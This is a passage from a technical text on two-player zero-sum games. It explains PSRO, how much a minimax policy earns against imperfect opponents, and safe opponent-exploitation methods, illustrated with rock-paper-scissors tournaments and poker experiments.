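1. estimates the learner's return for every pairing of a learner policy with an opponent policy;
2. solves the resulting matrix game, which gives a mixture of policies for each side;
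3. finds or trains a best response to each side's mixture, allowing any policy in the full game;
4. adds these best responses to the populations.

The process can stop when neither best response improves on the value of the matrix game, because the duality gap is then zero. In the two-stage game, start with A then U for the learner and L then l for the opponent, and let the learner always take 3 in s3:

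| Round | Learner's policies | Opponent's policies | Value of the small game | Learner's floor in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A–U | L–l | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | A–U | L–l, R | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A–U, B | L–l, R | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 | A–U, B | L–l, R, L–r | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A–U, B, A–D | L–l, R, L–r | 1 | 1 |

In round 3, the learner plays A then U with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. This earns 1.2 against both opponents in the population, more than V*. The opponent's best response in the full game is L then r, against which the mixture earns 0. Once the population includes that opponent, the learner's best response is A then D. In round 5, the learner plays A then U with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and A then D with probability 1/6, which is equivalent to the minimax policy. The method needed three of the learner's eight plans and three of the opponent's six.

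The learner's exploitability stayed at 1 until the last round. Such slow progress is sometimes unavoidable when PSRO chooses its mixtures using only the payoffs inside the population. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) construct, for any such version of PSRO, games with N policies per player in which it either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add all N policies first. In some of these games, a rule with access to all the payoffs would have needed only a few additions.

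Global PSRO considers opponents outside the population when choosing which policy to add. It trains best responses to several different mixtures, then estimates the lowest exploitability a mixture could reach if each candidate joined the population. It adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the exploiter trained for that estimate. In the reported experiments, Global PSRO reached lower exploitability than earlier versions while adding fewer policies. In large games the estimates come from trained exploiters, so a weak exploiter can make a poor candidate look good.

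Population training has also reduced measured exploitability in the commercial fighting game Street Fighter, though not to zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests in which researchers froze the highest-rated policy from each training method and trained PPO exploiters against it until the exploiters stopped improving. Almost all the policies from two-player methods, which included PSRO and league training (practice against a varied pool of opponents), were harder to exploit than the single-player policy they started from. Even so, the researchers concluded that current methods struggle to learn unexploitable policies in this game.

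## What a minimax policy earns against an opponent who is not at equilibrium

A minimax policy earns V* against its worst opponent and at least V* against every other. Any excess over V* is exactly the sum of the value the opponent loses with each action it plays.

### What each opponent action costs

Take a minimax policy μ that is Markov, and let F(s) be its floor from state s onwards, the lowest expected return that any opponent can hold it to from there. At the starting state, F equals V*. Now suppose the opponent plays b in state s and replies to μ as well as possible from the next step on. The cost of b is the amount by which the learner's expected return then exceeds F(s):

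c(s, b) = Σ over a of μ(a | s) · [ r(s, a, b) + Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, b) · F(s′) ] − F(s)

When the learner plays its minimax policy μ, no opponent action b can hold its expected return below the minimax value. The opponent's expected loss from playing b instead of a best reply to μ is therefore never negative, and it is zero when b is itself a best reply. Because the game is zero-sum, the learner gains whatever the opponent loses.

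If we rearrange the formula, the learner's expected reward at each step is c(s, b) + F(s) minus the expected F of the next state. When we add up the steps of an episode, the F of each next state cancels the F at the start of the following step. Only the first F remains, and that is V*. Therefore

V(μ, ν) − V* = expected sum, over the steps of the episode, of c(s, b),

where s is the state at that step and b is the opponent's action there. The terms cancel after every history, so the identity also holds for opponents with memory. In a discounted game, we multiply a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ. Researchers in reinforcement learning call the general version the performance difference lemma.

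A learner playing its minimax policy μ earns more than the game's value V* only if the opponent sometimes plays an action that is not a best reply to μ. The actions an equilibrium opponent plays are all best replies to μ, because the learner earns exactly V* against that opponent and no opponent can hold the learner below V*. The learner therefore still earns exactly V* against an opponent who plays those same actions in the wrong proportions.

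In the two-stage game, the minimax policy makes L and R equally good for the opponent in s1, and l and r equally good in s2, so the learner earns 1 whichever of these the opponent plays. If the opponent plays M, the learner earns 2 and the opponent does 1 worse. The learner's expected return against any opponent is therefore 1 plus the probability that the opponent plays M.

| Opponent | Minimax policy earns | Best-response value | Forgone gain |
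|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| L, then l | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| L, then r | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Always R | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| L 90%, R 10%, equilibrium mixture in s2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Always M | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Uniformly random | 1.33 | 2 | 0.67 |

The forgone gain is the best-response value minus what the minimax policy earns. The opponent's exploitability, V†(ν) − V*, is this forgone gain plus whatever the minimax policy earns above V*. An opponent who always plays M and one who plays L then l both have an exploitability of 2, but the minimax policy earns 1 above V* against the first and only V* against the second.

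### Games in which the minimax policy never gains

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the minimax policy plays each action a third of the time. Its expected return is 0 against every opponent, even one who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper. The essay *Rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* criticizes random play for doing no better against the worst programs than against the best.

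The opponent needs no skill to break even against a minimax policy. As *Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* points out, it only has to find one action that some equilibrium policy uses and keep playing it.

*Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) notes that in a symmetric zero-sum game, a minimax policy that uses every action never wins anything on average. This follows from the identity, because the opponent could play the same policy, so every action is part of an equilibrium and the opponent gives up nothing by playing it. Without symmetry, a minimax policy that uses every action can still win on average. In s1 of the two-stage game, the learner uses both A and B, but the opponent still gives up 1 by playing M.

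In Ponssard's one-card game, only the opponent sees whether the card is high or low, and only some of its errors reduce its payoff against the minimax policy. An opponent who drops out with a high card gets 0 instead of the average of 5/3 it would get by raising. With a low card, it averages 0 whether it raises or drops out, so how often it bluffs doesn't affect its payoff. The minimax learner loses 5/6 on average whether the opponent bluffs with every low card or never bluffs. A best response would lose only 1/2 on average in either case, by always calling the opponent who always bluffs and always folding to the one who never does.

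### Choosing among minimax policies

Two minimax policies can guarantee the same minimum payoff but earn different amounts against an opponent who makes mistakes. If the learner would take 1 instead of 3 in s3, playing M no longer hurts the opponent, so the learner gains nothing from it.

This policy and the one that takes 3 both have zero exploitability, so the measure doesn't distinguish them. A method that stops at the first policy whose worst-case return equals the value of the game might return either one. Backward induction avoids the problem in this game because it solves every state.

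*Mistakes in Games* (2019) defines a mistake as an action that has zero probability in every Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, two linear programs can test whether an action is a mistake. The first finds the value of the game. The second finds the highest probability that any equilibrium policy gives the action, and the action is a mistake if that probability is zero. In general-sum games, deciding whether an action is a mistake is NP-hard, so probably no fast method works in every case.

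M is a mistake in this sense, because the learner could earn more than 1 against an opponent who played it with any positive probability. Taking 1 in s3 is not a mistake by this definition, because it is part of an equilibrium, even though it never does better than taking 3 and sometimes does worse. *Mistakes in Games* proves that the definition can fail to count such weakly dominated choices as mistakes, and proposes a stricter one that considers only equilibria without weakly dominated strategies. Taking 1 is a mistake under the stricter definition.

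Call an action a mistake if no equilibrium strategy of the opponent ever plays it. For every mistake in a matrix game, at least one minimax policy earns more than the value of the game when the opponent makes it. This follows from strict complementarity, a standard result on linear programs. Any average of minimax policies is also minimax, so averaging one such policy for each mistake gives a single minimax policy that earns more than the value against all of them.

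Trembling-hand perfection, an older refinement of Nash equilibrium, allows for players who "tremble" and play every strategy with some tiny probability, as Ganzfried (2022) explains in *Safe Equilibrium*. In the two-stage game, even a slight tremble towards M makes it strictly better to take 3.

Refinements still leave the learner some choices. Suppose the learner picks X or Y, and the opponent has three actions. The first is safe and always gives the learner 0, the second gives it 2 for X and 0 for Y, and the third gives it 0 for X and 2 for Y. Every learner policy guarantees 0, and none can guarantee more, because the opponent can always play the safe action. If the opponent errs by playing the second action, X earns 2, and if it errs by playing the third, Y earns 2. An equal mixture earns 1 on average from either error. A learner that suspects which error the opponent makes can therefore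 favor X or Y without lowering its guaranteed payoff.

In rock-paper-scissors, the learner's only minimax policy is to play each move with equal probability. This earns zero on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. To earn more against such an opponent, the learner has to leave the minimax policy, and some methods do this while limiting the possible loss.

### Rock-paper-scissors tournaments

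Computer rock-paper-scissors tournaments show how large the forgone gain can be. Darse Billings organised two, in September 1999 and July 2000 (ICGA, *Roshambo*). When he announced the first, he refused to accept a program that simply played at random, saying it was certain to finish in the middle of the field because it couldn't exploit the weaker programs (Billings, 1999, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*). Scores in a zero-sum round robin add up to zero, so the expected score of random play is exactly the average. If a few programs lose very heavily, most of the others can finish above that average.

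Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, collected 43 programs from these competitions and played them against each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. They also scored some fixed policies against the same field:

| Player | Average score per match | Largest average loss to any of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg (winner in 2000) | 288 | 4 |
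| Iocaine Powder (winner in 1999) | 255 | 5 |
| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

The 9 for random play is mostly noise, since the largest of 43 noisy averages tends to be above zero.

Lanctot and colleagues also trained eight reinforcement learners against each program separately. The best of the eight won 420 points per match on average, so a random player missed out on at least that much against the average program. Greenberg won about two thirds of that amount without being told which program it was playing.

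These numbers are larger than they would be against serious opponents only, because 18 of the 43 programs were seed entries, some of them deliberately weak, such as one that always plays rock and one that follows the digits of pi. But the programs that people submitted to win were also predictable. A neural network trained to guess their next move was right between 48 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the program, compared with a third of the time for guesses against a random player.

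Lanctot and colleagues found that training only for low exploitability gave results close to those of random play. They used Regularized Nash Dynamics, an algorithm that approaches a Nash equilibrium in self-play, and its average score was slightly below zero. They describe the resulting policy as hard to exploit but unable to exploit others.

Results are similar when entries are scored by matches won instead of points. RPSContest's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from an online league with 1,000-round matches, reports that random entries win about half their matches and rank near the middle, while the top entries win 80 to 90 per cent.

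*How to Win at Rock-Paper-Scissors* (MIT Technology Review, 2014) reports that the first large-scale measurements of human play revealed a pattern that opponents can exploit.

### Poker

Equilibrium play earns more in poker than in rock-paper-scissors because many poker errors, such as folding a strong hand, lose money against it. Schmid describes DeepStack as the first program to beat professional players at no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players choose the size of their bets. DeepStack approximates equilibrium play during each hand and doesn't try to adapt to its opponent. The value of the game averaged over both seats is zero, so the program's winnings had to come from actions that lost the professionals money.

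Against weak players, a program that adapts can win much more than one that keeps playing an approximate equilibrium. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) describes an earlier algorithm, Deviation-Based Best Response, which first plays an approximate equilibrium while recording the opponent's actions, then exploits the opponent's deviations from that equilibrium. Against weak programs in two-player limit hold'em, it won significantly more than the approximate equilibrium did over the same hands.

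The responses that Johanson and colleagues computed to seven limit hold'em programs give a rough upper limit on the gain a minimax policy forgoes. A near-equilibrium program that alternates seats earns at least about zero, so it can't forgo much more than the best-response value. That limit is small for the strongest of the seven and very large for the weak program A60. A learner may be able to get most of the gain against A60, but only if it can tell which program it is playing, since the response to A60 lost heavily to all the other programs.

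### When the smaller return is worth accepting

A minimax policy can't forgo more than the opponent's exploitability, so it gives up little against an opponent that is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, where the minimax policy is to play uniformly at random, none of the 43 programs won more than about 4 points per 1,000 rounds from the program Greenberg. A specially designed program might win more, but a learner without one gives up almost nothing by playing at random against Greenberg.

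Short matches also favour the minimax policy. Suppose an opponent plays scissors 40 per cent of the time, and rock and paper 30 per cent each. Always playing rock gains an average of 0.1 points per round, but the result of each round has a standard deviation of about 0.83. The expected total gain doesn't reach two standard deviations of the total score until about round 276. A learner that has to discover the bias needs more rounds, and it may guess the wrong bias.

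Schmid illustrates the choice with a simplified chess position in which only captured material counts. One move wins a pawn whatever the opponent does. Another wins a rook against almost every reply but loses a queen against one. Schmid's maximin player takes the pawn without estimating how likely the opponent is to find that one reply. With the usual values of 1 for a pawn, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, the risky move is better on average if the opponent finds it less than about 29 per cent of the time.

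An opponent may also set a trap for a learner that tries to exploit it. In the discussion after Billings's announcement, one participant proposed losing the first 50 rounds with an obvious pattern and then beating the program that had learned to rely on it. Billings distinguished "optimal" play, which can't lose on average, from "maximal" play, which tries to exploit weaknesses and always takes a risk to do so. Iocaine Powder won in 1999 but came third a year later. Phasenbott's results show the same risk against a single field of opponents. It averaged 232 points per match but lost 112 to the opponent it did worst against.

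The gain can also shrink against unfamiliar opponents. A reinforcement learner that Lanctot and colleagues trained on the whole field averaged 220 points per match, but one trained on 33 programs and tested on the other ten averaged only 120 to 130. That is still far above zero, so in this field, training against some programs helped against others.

*Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) acknowledges that successfully exploiting an opponent would earn more than equilibrium play, even in two-player zero-sum games, but notes that this is very difficult in very large games. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022) write in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* that equilibrium play is too conservative against opponents of limited rationality, while a best response to an estimated opponent model is vulnerable to errors in the estimate.

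### The critique of equilibrium as a goal

In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) make the best-known objection to treating equilibrium as the aim of multi-agent learning. They argue that a player who used the equilibrium strategy in a rock-paper-scissors tournament would not win. Their example is a 2005 competition in Toronto with 495 entrants, whose champion said he read his opponents' minds and didn't plan his throws in advance.

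The example is partly a joke, as they admit, and it is weak evidence. If the event was a straight knockout, the champion had to win nine matches. A random player has about one chance in 512 of doing that, and someone skilled enough to win 60 per cent of matches has about one in 100. So few people play at random that we would rarely see one win even if skill made no difference. The computer tournaments, with long matches and a score for every round, support their point much better.

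More generally, Shoham and colleagues argue that no player in a repeated game can consider every strategy, because a strategy specifies how to act after every possible history. They therefore expect equilibria to be poor guides to how real players act, or should act, in complex games. They make exceptions for simple games repeated many times, where they expect two players to approach equilibrium eventually, and for poker, where approximate equilibria had already helped people build strong programs.

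In an earlier version of the critique, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) call the learning results for zero-sum games, such as Littman's minimax-Q, unproblematic. They object to extending these results to general-sum games and judging an algorithm by whether it converges to a Nash equilibrium when it plays itself. In their view, a player has a reason to follow a max-min strategy but not a Nash strategy, and a game with several equilibria leaves open which one to follow.

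Shoham, Powers and Grenager propose asking which learning strategy is best against a fixed class of opponents, instead of whether learning converges. Under this "AI agenda", as they call it, a policy's score depends on who is in the class, and they acknowledge that someone has to specify it. Two scoring formats in the rock-paper-scissors competitions that Billings organised show how much the choice of opponents matters. In the round robin, every point counted, so programs profited from beating weak entrants heavily. The other format repeatedly removed the lowest finishers until only strong programs were left, so there was much less to gain from exploitation.

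Stone (2007) takes the objection further in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*. In robot soccer, each player has ten teammates and eleven opponents, sees only part of the field and makes decisions ten times a second. In principle this is a game with equilibria, but Stone saw little hope of finding one with the methods of the time. He argues that describing the problem as a game does little to solve it, and concludes that no single algorithm is right for every multi-agent problem.

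The case for playing an equilibrium policy is strongest in two-player zero-sum games. *Student of Games* (2021) calls such a policy "perfect defence" because no opponent can beat it on average over both seats, and it can still win if the opponent errs. The paper restricts its methods to these games because the guarantee means less in others. Ganzfried and Sun agree about the guarantee but conclude that learning to exploit opponents is desirable in every class of games, including this one.

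Lanctot and colleagues argue that neither average return nor exploitability alone is enough to judge a player. They subtract a program's largest average loss from its average score, which gives Greenberg 285 and Phasenbott 121. Weighting the two measures equally is a convention, and the right weight depends on how often the program is likely to meet an opponent that can beat it.

Suppose Phasenbott meets its worst opponent in the field with probability q and a randomly drawn program otherwise. It does better than random play if 232(1 − q) exceeds 112q, which means q must be below about 67 per cent. If its worst opponent could win every round, the limit would fall to about 19 per cent.

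## Exploiting an opponent without giving up the floor

The learner can choose from a range of compromises between the minimax policy, which has the highest possible floor, and the best response, which earns the most against a particular opponent. How much it gains for each unit of floor it gives up depends on the game, and we can calculate this exactly for the two-stage game.

### The price of a gain in the two-stage game

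Suppose the learner expects the opponent to play L and then l. The minimax policy earns 1 against this opponent. Playing A then U earns 3, but its floor is 0.

If the learner always takes 3 in s3, three probabilities that add up to 1 describe its policy: x for playing A then U, y for A then D, and z for B. The expected return is 3x against L then l, 6y against L then r, and 2z against R. Against M, the expected return is never below 1, so M doesn't affect the floor.

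For the floor to be at least 1 − ε, both 6y and 2z must be at least 1 − ε. This limits x:

x = 1 − y − z ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)/6 − (1 − ε)/2 = (1 + 2ε)/3

The return against L then l is 3x, so it can't exceed 1 + 2ε. The learner reaches this maximum by making y and z as small as the floor allows. With ε = 0.1, y is 0.15 and z is 0.45, so x is 0.4. The learner then plays A with probability 0.55 and, in s2, U with probability 0.4/0.55, or about 0.73. It earns 1.2 if the opponent plays L then l, and 0.9 if the opponent switches to R or to L then r.

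The learner therefore gains two points for each point of floor it gives up if its guess is right. The trade raises its average payoff if the opponent plays L then l with probability above one third, even if the opponent otherwise picks the worst reply for the learner.

### Safe best responses

A safe best response is the policy that earns the most against a model of the opponent among policies whose exploitability is at most a budget ε. The policy with x = 0.4 is the safe best response to L then l when ε = 0.1.

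A linear program can find a strategy that maximises the return against the model while guaranteeing at least V* − ε against every opponent plan. It resembles the program for the value of a matrix game, with complete plans as the actions. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues considered the method infeasible even for games of moderate size and knew of only one application, to rock-paper-scissors.

The learner can always partially exploit the opponent by tossing a biased coin before each episode and playing the best response on heads and the minimax policy on tails. This is optimal against L then l in the two-stage game, where heads with probability ε gives the same x, y and z as the calculation above. In other games the learner can do better. If the opponent in rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, a learner who plays paper a third of the time and the uniform policy otherwise wins 1/3 per round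 on average and has an exploitability of 1/3. A learner who plays paper two thirds of the time and rock one third has the same exploitability but wins 2/3 per round.

Mixing two policies by coin toss averages their returns against the model, and the mixture's floor is at least the average of their floors. The best return for a given budget is therefore a concave function of the budget, so the first points of floor the learner gives up raise its return against the model by at least as much as later ones.

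### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues proposed a way to find such compromises with ordinary equilibrium solvers. Their example is a player who has a model of an old version of a program and expects the new version to play three quarters of its hands identically. The procedure is as follows:

1. Build a model of the opponent and choose a probability p that it is right.
2. Change the game so that a coin toss at the start, which the learner can't see, forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p. Otherwise the opponent plays freely.
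3. Solve the changed game for an equilibrium and play the learner's side of it.

A restricted Nash response maximises p times the return against the opponent model plus 1 − p times the floor. With p = 0 it is a minimax policy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

Every restricted Nash response with p above 0 is also a safe best response for a budget equal to its own exploitability. If another policy earned more against the model without being more exploitable, it would have a higher weighted total, so the original policy would not be a restricted Nash response.

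However, varying p doesn't always produce every safe best response. In the two-stage game, with L then l as the model, the weighted total on the trade-off line is

p(1 + 2ε) + (1 − p)(1 − ε) = 1 + (3p − 1)ε.

This is largest at ε = 0 if p is below 1/3 and at ε = 1 if p is above 1/3. The solution therefore jumps from the minimax policy to A then U as p passes 1/3, and a learner can't get an exploitability of exactly 0.1 by adjusting p. At p = 1/3 all the compromises tie, so a solver may return any of them. In rock-paper-scissors against a model that always plays rock, any p between 1/3 and 2/3 gives the policy without scissors.

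Larger games have more such intermediate policies. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, a near-equilibrium program won 93 millibets per hand from the weak program A60, a small fraction of what the response to A60 won. Johanson and colleagues computed restricted Nash responses to models of two other programs, PsOpti4 and A80, for many values of p. Both trade-off curves were strongly concave, so the learner could greatly reduce its exploitability by giving up a little of its winnings against the model. They measured this in a simplified version of the game that merges similar hands. Each response took less than a day to compute on one processor.

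In Markov games with several steps, the opponent's early actions are evidence about how the hidden coin fell, so the learner may need memory. The data-biased responses of Johanson and Bowling avoid this by tossing a separate coin at every decision, with a probability that can differ between decisions. If the opponent model is Markov, the game then stays Markov and backward induction can solve it. However, the solution may no longer be a safe best response. In the two-stage game with p = 0.6 at every decision, the solution always plays A and then plays U two thirds of the time. It earns 2 against L then l but has a floor of 0, whereas the policy on the trade-off line that earns 2 has a floor of 0.5.

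### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A learner with a fixed budget can lose up to ε in every episode, so its possible total loss keeps growing. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, presented methods that keep the expected total at or above V* per episode by basing the budget on the opponent's past mistakes. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that these methods depend on gifts. An opponent makes a gift when it plays a policy that isn't a best response to one of the learner's equilibrium policies.

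The most flexible of the methods, "risk what you've won in expectation", keeps an account of gifts:

1. The account k starts at 0.
2. In each episode the learner plays a safe best response to its current model of the opponent, with a budget of k.
3. After the episode, the learner works out what its policy earns on average against the opponent's observed actions, subtracts V*, and adds the result to k. Where play didn't show what the opponent would have done, it assumes the choice that is worst for itself.

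In the two-stage game, the opponent's only gift is M. If the opponent plays M once against the minimax policy, k rises to 1, so the learner can safely play A then U, which has an exploitability of 1. If the opponent answers with R, the learner gets 0 and k falls back to 0, but the learner's expected total over the two episodes is still 2 + 0 = 2, which is twice V*. If the opponent plays L then l, the learner gets 3 and k rises to 3, so it can keep exploiting the opponent.

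The account never becomes negative, because the learner never risks more than the account holds. On average, the account also never exceeds the amount by which the learner's expected returns have beaten V*, because the learner assumes the worst case wherever it lacks evidence. The learner's expected total return over T episodes is therefore at least T·V*.

The account must use expected returns because actual returns include luck. Suppose the opponent plays L then l against the minimax policy in the first episode. With probability 1/3 the learner gets 3, which is 2 above V*. If it risked this surplus by playing A then U in the second episode, an opponent who had seen the result would play R, and the learner would get 0. In the other two thirds of cases, the learner would keep to the minimax policy and expect 1. Its expected total over the two episodes would be 1 + 2/3, less than 2V*.

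The weakness of the method is that many exploitable opponents never make a gift. Against an opponent who always plays L then l, k stays at 0 and the learner earns 1 per episode forever, although it could earn 3. In rock-paper-scissors, no policy is a gift. Müller and colleagues also point out that Ganzfried and Sandholm prove safety but don't guarantee how much their methods gain.

These methods require an exact equilibrium policy, which is unavailable in large games. Jeary and Turrini replace V* in the account with the floor of whatever policy the learner starts from, and the total then stays at or above that floor. They tested this in Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker in which each player holds one card, using a six-card version and matches of 1,000 hands. The table gives average winnings per hand for the first player, whose game value is about −0.061:

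| Starting policy | Floor | Random opponent: fixed policy | Random opponent: with the account | Opponent who turns hostile: fixed policy | Opponent who turns hostile: with the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-equilibrium | −0.061 | 0.141 | 0.270 | −0.041 | −0.035 |
| Borrowed from a three-card game | −0.098 | 0.036 | 0.481 | −0.085 | −0.047 |

The opponent that turns hostile plays at random for 100 hands and then plays a best response for the remaining 900. The account helped in every case. The cruder starting policy earned more against the random opponent, because a lower floor makes it easier for the opponent to give gifts, which the learner can then risk. The cruder policy did worse against the opponent that turned hostile.

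### Exploiting for a constant total loss

Müller and colleagues let their learner risk a small expected loss before the opponent has made any mistakes. This loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds the learner plays. In return, its external regret, the shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight, grows only in proportion to √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Against an opponent who keeps repeating an exploitable policy, the winnings grow in proportion to T, so the shortfall becomes a small fraction of them.

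The learner mixes two ways of playing. One is the minimax policy. The other is a no-regret algorithm, which shifts probability towards actions that have done well and whose external regret grows more slowly than T. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and A actions to choose from, the method works like this:

1. Compute R = (1/δ)·√(2T ln A), where δ is the smallest probability that the minimax policy gives to any action. R is an upper limit on the regret of the no-regret algorithm.
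2. In each round, follow the no-regret algorithm with probability α and the minimax policy otherwise. At first α is 1/R.
3. Estimate how every action would have done. The learner sees only the result of the action it played, so it divides that result by the probability of playing the action and counts the other actions as zero. These estimates are right on average.
4. When the estimates put the best fixed policy more than 2R ahead of the minimax policy, double α, restart the no-regret algorithm and begin a new phase.

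During a phase, the learner falls behind the minimax policy by at most αR, because it follows the no-regret algorithm only a share α of the time. A phase ends when the best fixed policy is 2R ahead of the minimax policy. The no-regret algorithm is then at least R ahead, so the learner has gained at least αR. The value of αR starts at 1 and doubles each phase. A learner in its fourth phase can lose at most 8 in that phase and gained at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 in the first three, so its total expected loss relative to the minimax policy is at most 1. The same bound holds in every phase.

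This guarantee covers the total payoff across rounds. Once α reaches 1, the learner no longer plays the minimax policy, and the floor in any single round can be very low, but the gains from earlier rounds offset that risk.

The theorem requires the minimax policy to play every action with probability at least δ, a condition called full support. Without it, the learner would have to risk extra losses to test actions the policy never plays. Müller and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Lattimore that if the safe policy always plays one action, a learner whose loss relative to it stays constant can have regret proportional to T against some other action. With full support, the learner can get information about every action while following the minimax policy.

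Rarely played actions still provide little information, and the bound on regret contains a factor of 1/δ. Müller and colleagues prove that some such factor is unavoidable. For some safe policies whose smallest action probability is δ, any learner that keeps its loss below a constant has worst-case regret of at least order √(T/δ) − δ^(−3/4)·T^(1/4). In their example, the safe policy plays the second of two actions with probability δ. That action is slightly better or worse than the first, and the learner can't find out which without playing it more often than the limit on its losses allows. The lower bound grows with 1/√δ and the method's bound with 1/δ, so there may be room for improvement.

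If the minimax policy never plays some actions, the learner can run the method on just the actions that policy plays. The learner's loss stays constant, but it competes only with the best policy restricted to those actions.

The constants in the proof imply a slow start, even against an opponent who always plays the same move. In rock-paper-scissors δ is 1/3, and for a match of 53,000 rounds R is about 1,024. With payoffs of 0, ½ and 1, paper beats the minimax policy by half a point per round against an opponent who always plays rock. Getting 2R ahead therefore takes about 4,100 rounds, and the ten doublings of α needed to switch fully to the no-regret algorithm take about 41,000.

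In Müller and colleagues' experiments, the learner started exploiting much sooner. They ran each 1,000-round Kuhn poker match five times. The combined method and the minimax policy never lost to each other, and both beat a plain no-regret algorithm. Against an opponent who bluffed too often with the lowest card, the minimax policy gained nothing. The plain no-regret algorithm lost money before it learned to exploit the bluffs, while the combined method avoided these losses and eventually won at a similar rate.

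### Markov games with unknown transitions

Müller and colleagues prove their results for matrix games and extensive-form games. An extensive-form game is a tree of possible moves, and its players may have private information. In the extensive-form games they consider, only one sequence of moves leads to each state, and players never forget what they have seen or done.

The two-stage game is such a tree. Its minimax policy never takes 1 in s3, so the learner has to drop that action. The smallest remaining probability is 1/6, for playing A and then D. If we divide payoffs by 6 to fit the theorem's scale, a limit of 1 on the scaled loss becomes 6 points in the original game. Against an opponent who always plays L then l, the learner would eventually earn close to 3 per episode, and its expected total would never fall more than 6 points behind V*. With the account of gifts, it would never earn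 more than 1 per episode.

The tree algorithm doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because its estimates divide only by the learner's own probabilities. In principle, we could apply it to any finite-horizon Markov game by treating every history as a separate state. But δ is then the smallest probability of any complete sequence of the learner's actions. With two actions and ten steps, some sequence has probability at most 1/1,024, so the factor 1/δ is at least 1,024. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of histories the learner can tell apart.

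A practical version for Markov games would have to share what it learns across histories that lead to the same state. There seems to be no such result yet with a constant loss when the transitions are unknown. Tian and colleagues show that sublinear regret against the best response in hindsight is statistically hard to achieve when the learner can't see the opponent's actions, so a full extension to that setting is unlikely. When the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, an algorithm from Liu and colleagues' work on adversarial opponents has regret against the best Markov policy that grows with √K over K episodes. Its bound on losses relative to V* also grows with √K, instead of staying constant.

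### Checking a policy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, keep a floor in every single episode by computing the exploitability of each policy before the learner plays it. The learner starts with a near-equilibrium policy and reconsiders it at a few checkpoints, six in a match of 800 hands. At each checkpoint it

1. compares how often the opponent takes each action in groups of similar situations with how often an equilibrium player would;
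2. counts a difference as real only if a confidence interval for the frequency lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency;
3. builds a cautious model, which changes the equilibrium policy by the smallest difference that the interval allows;
4. solves for a restricted response to that model, using the version with a separate coin at every decision;
5. computes the best response to the new policy in the full game, and adopts the policy only if its exploitability is within a fixed budget.

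The learner tries at most two higher values of p at each checkpoint and lowers p if the current value no longer fits the budget. The confidence intervals remain valid however often the learner checks them. Against a fixed opponent, and under some simplifying assumptions, the chance of ever mistaking equilibrium behaviour for a weakness is at most 5 per cent.

The main test was Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker with six cards and two rounds of betting. The 24 opponents were equilibrium policies with deliberate flaws. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and the other half deviated slightly in many situations. In the last fifth of each 800-hand match, the method averaged 0.209 chips per hand more than the value of the game, and its exploitability never exceeded the allowed 0.15 chips per hand.

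Li and Huang compared this with simple mixing, in which the learner played a full best response to the same model in half the hands and the equilibrium policy in the rest. Simple mixing earned slightly more, 0.227, but its exploitability reached 2.04, almost 14 times the budget. Because the model differs little from equilibrium, many actions earn almost the same against it, and a best response picks among them regardless of how easily an opponent could exploit them. Simple mixing still makes these choices in half the hands. A restricted response avoids the most exploitable ones because it must also do well against the free opponent. Against an opponent who called too often, the restricted response with p = 0.5 kept 46 per cent of the full best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability.

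On Leduc, a restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 earned 0.193 and reached an exploitability of 0.143, so the schedule added only a little to the gain, but it does enforce the budget. In a smaller comparison, fixing p at 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248.

Li and Huang also tested Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player and a larger Leduc game with five card ranks instead of three. The gate in the table is an alternative method that uses a tenth of the hands to test a suspected weakness and switches to a full best response only when its winnings confirm the weakness.

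| Game | Budget | Gain per hand | Gain of the gate | Highest exploitability | Highest exploitability of simple mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.034 | 0.150 | 2.04 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.05 | 0.181 | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| Larger Leduc | 0.15 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.088 | 1.52 |

### When evidence is thin

The method gained almost nothing in the larger Leduc game, where all 12 opponents deviated slightly in many situations. The learner has to see an action often before it can confirm a small change in its frequency. Li and Huang estimate that distinguishing a frequency of 0.28 from an equilibrium frequency of 0.10 takes about 1,000 observations, while 800 hands of ordinary Leduc give 40 to 155 observations per group of situations.

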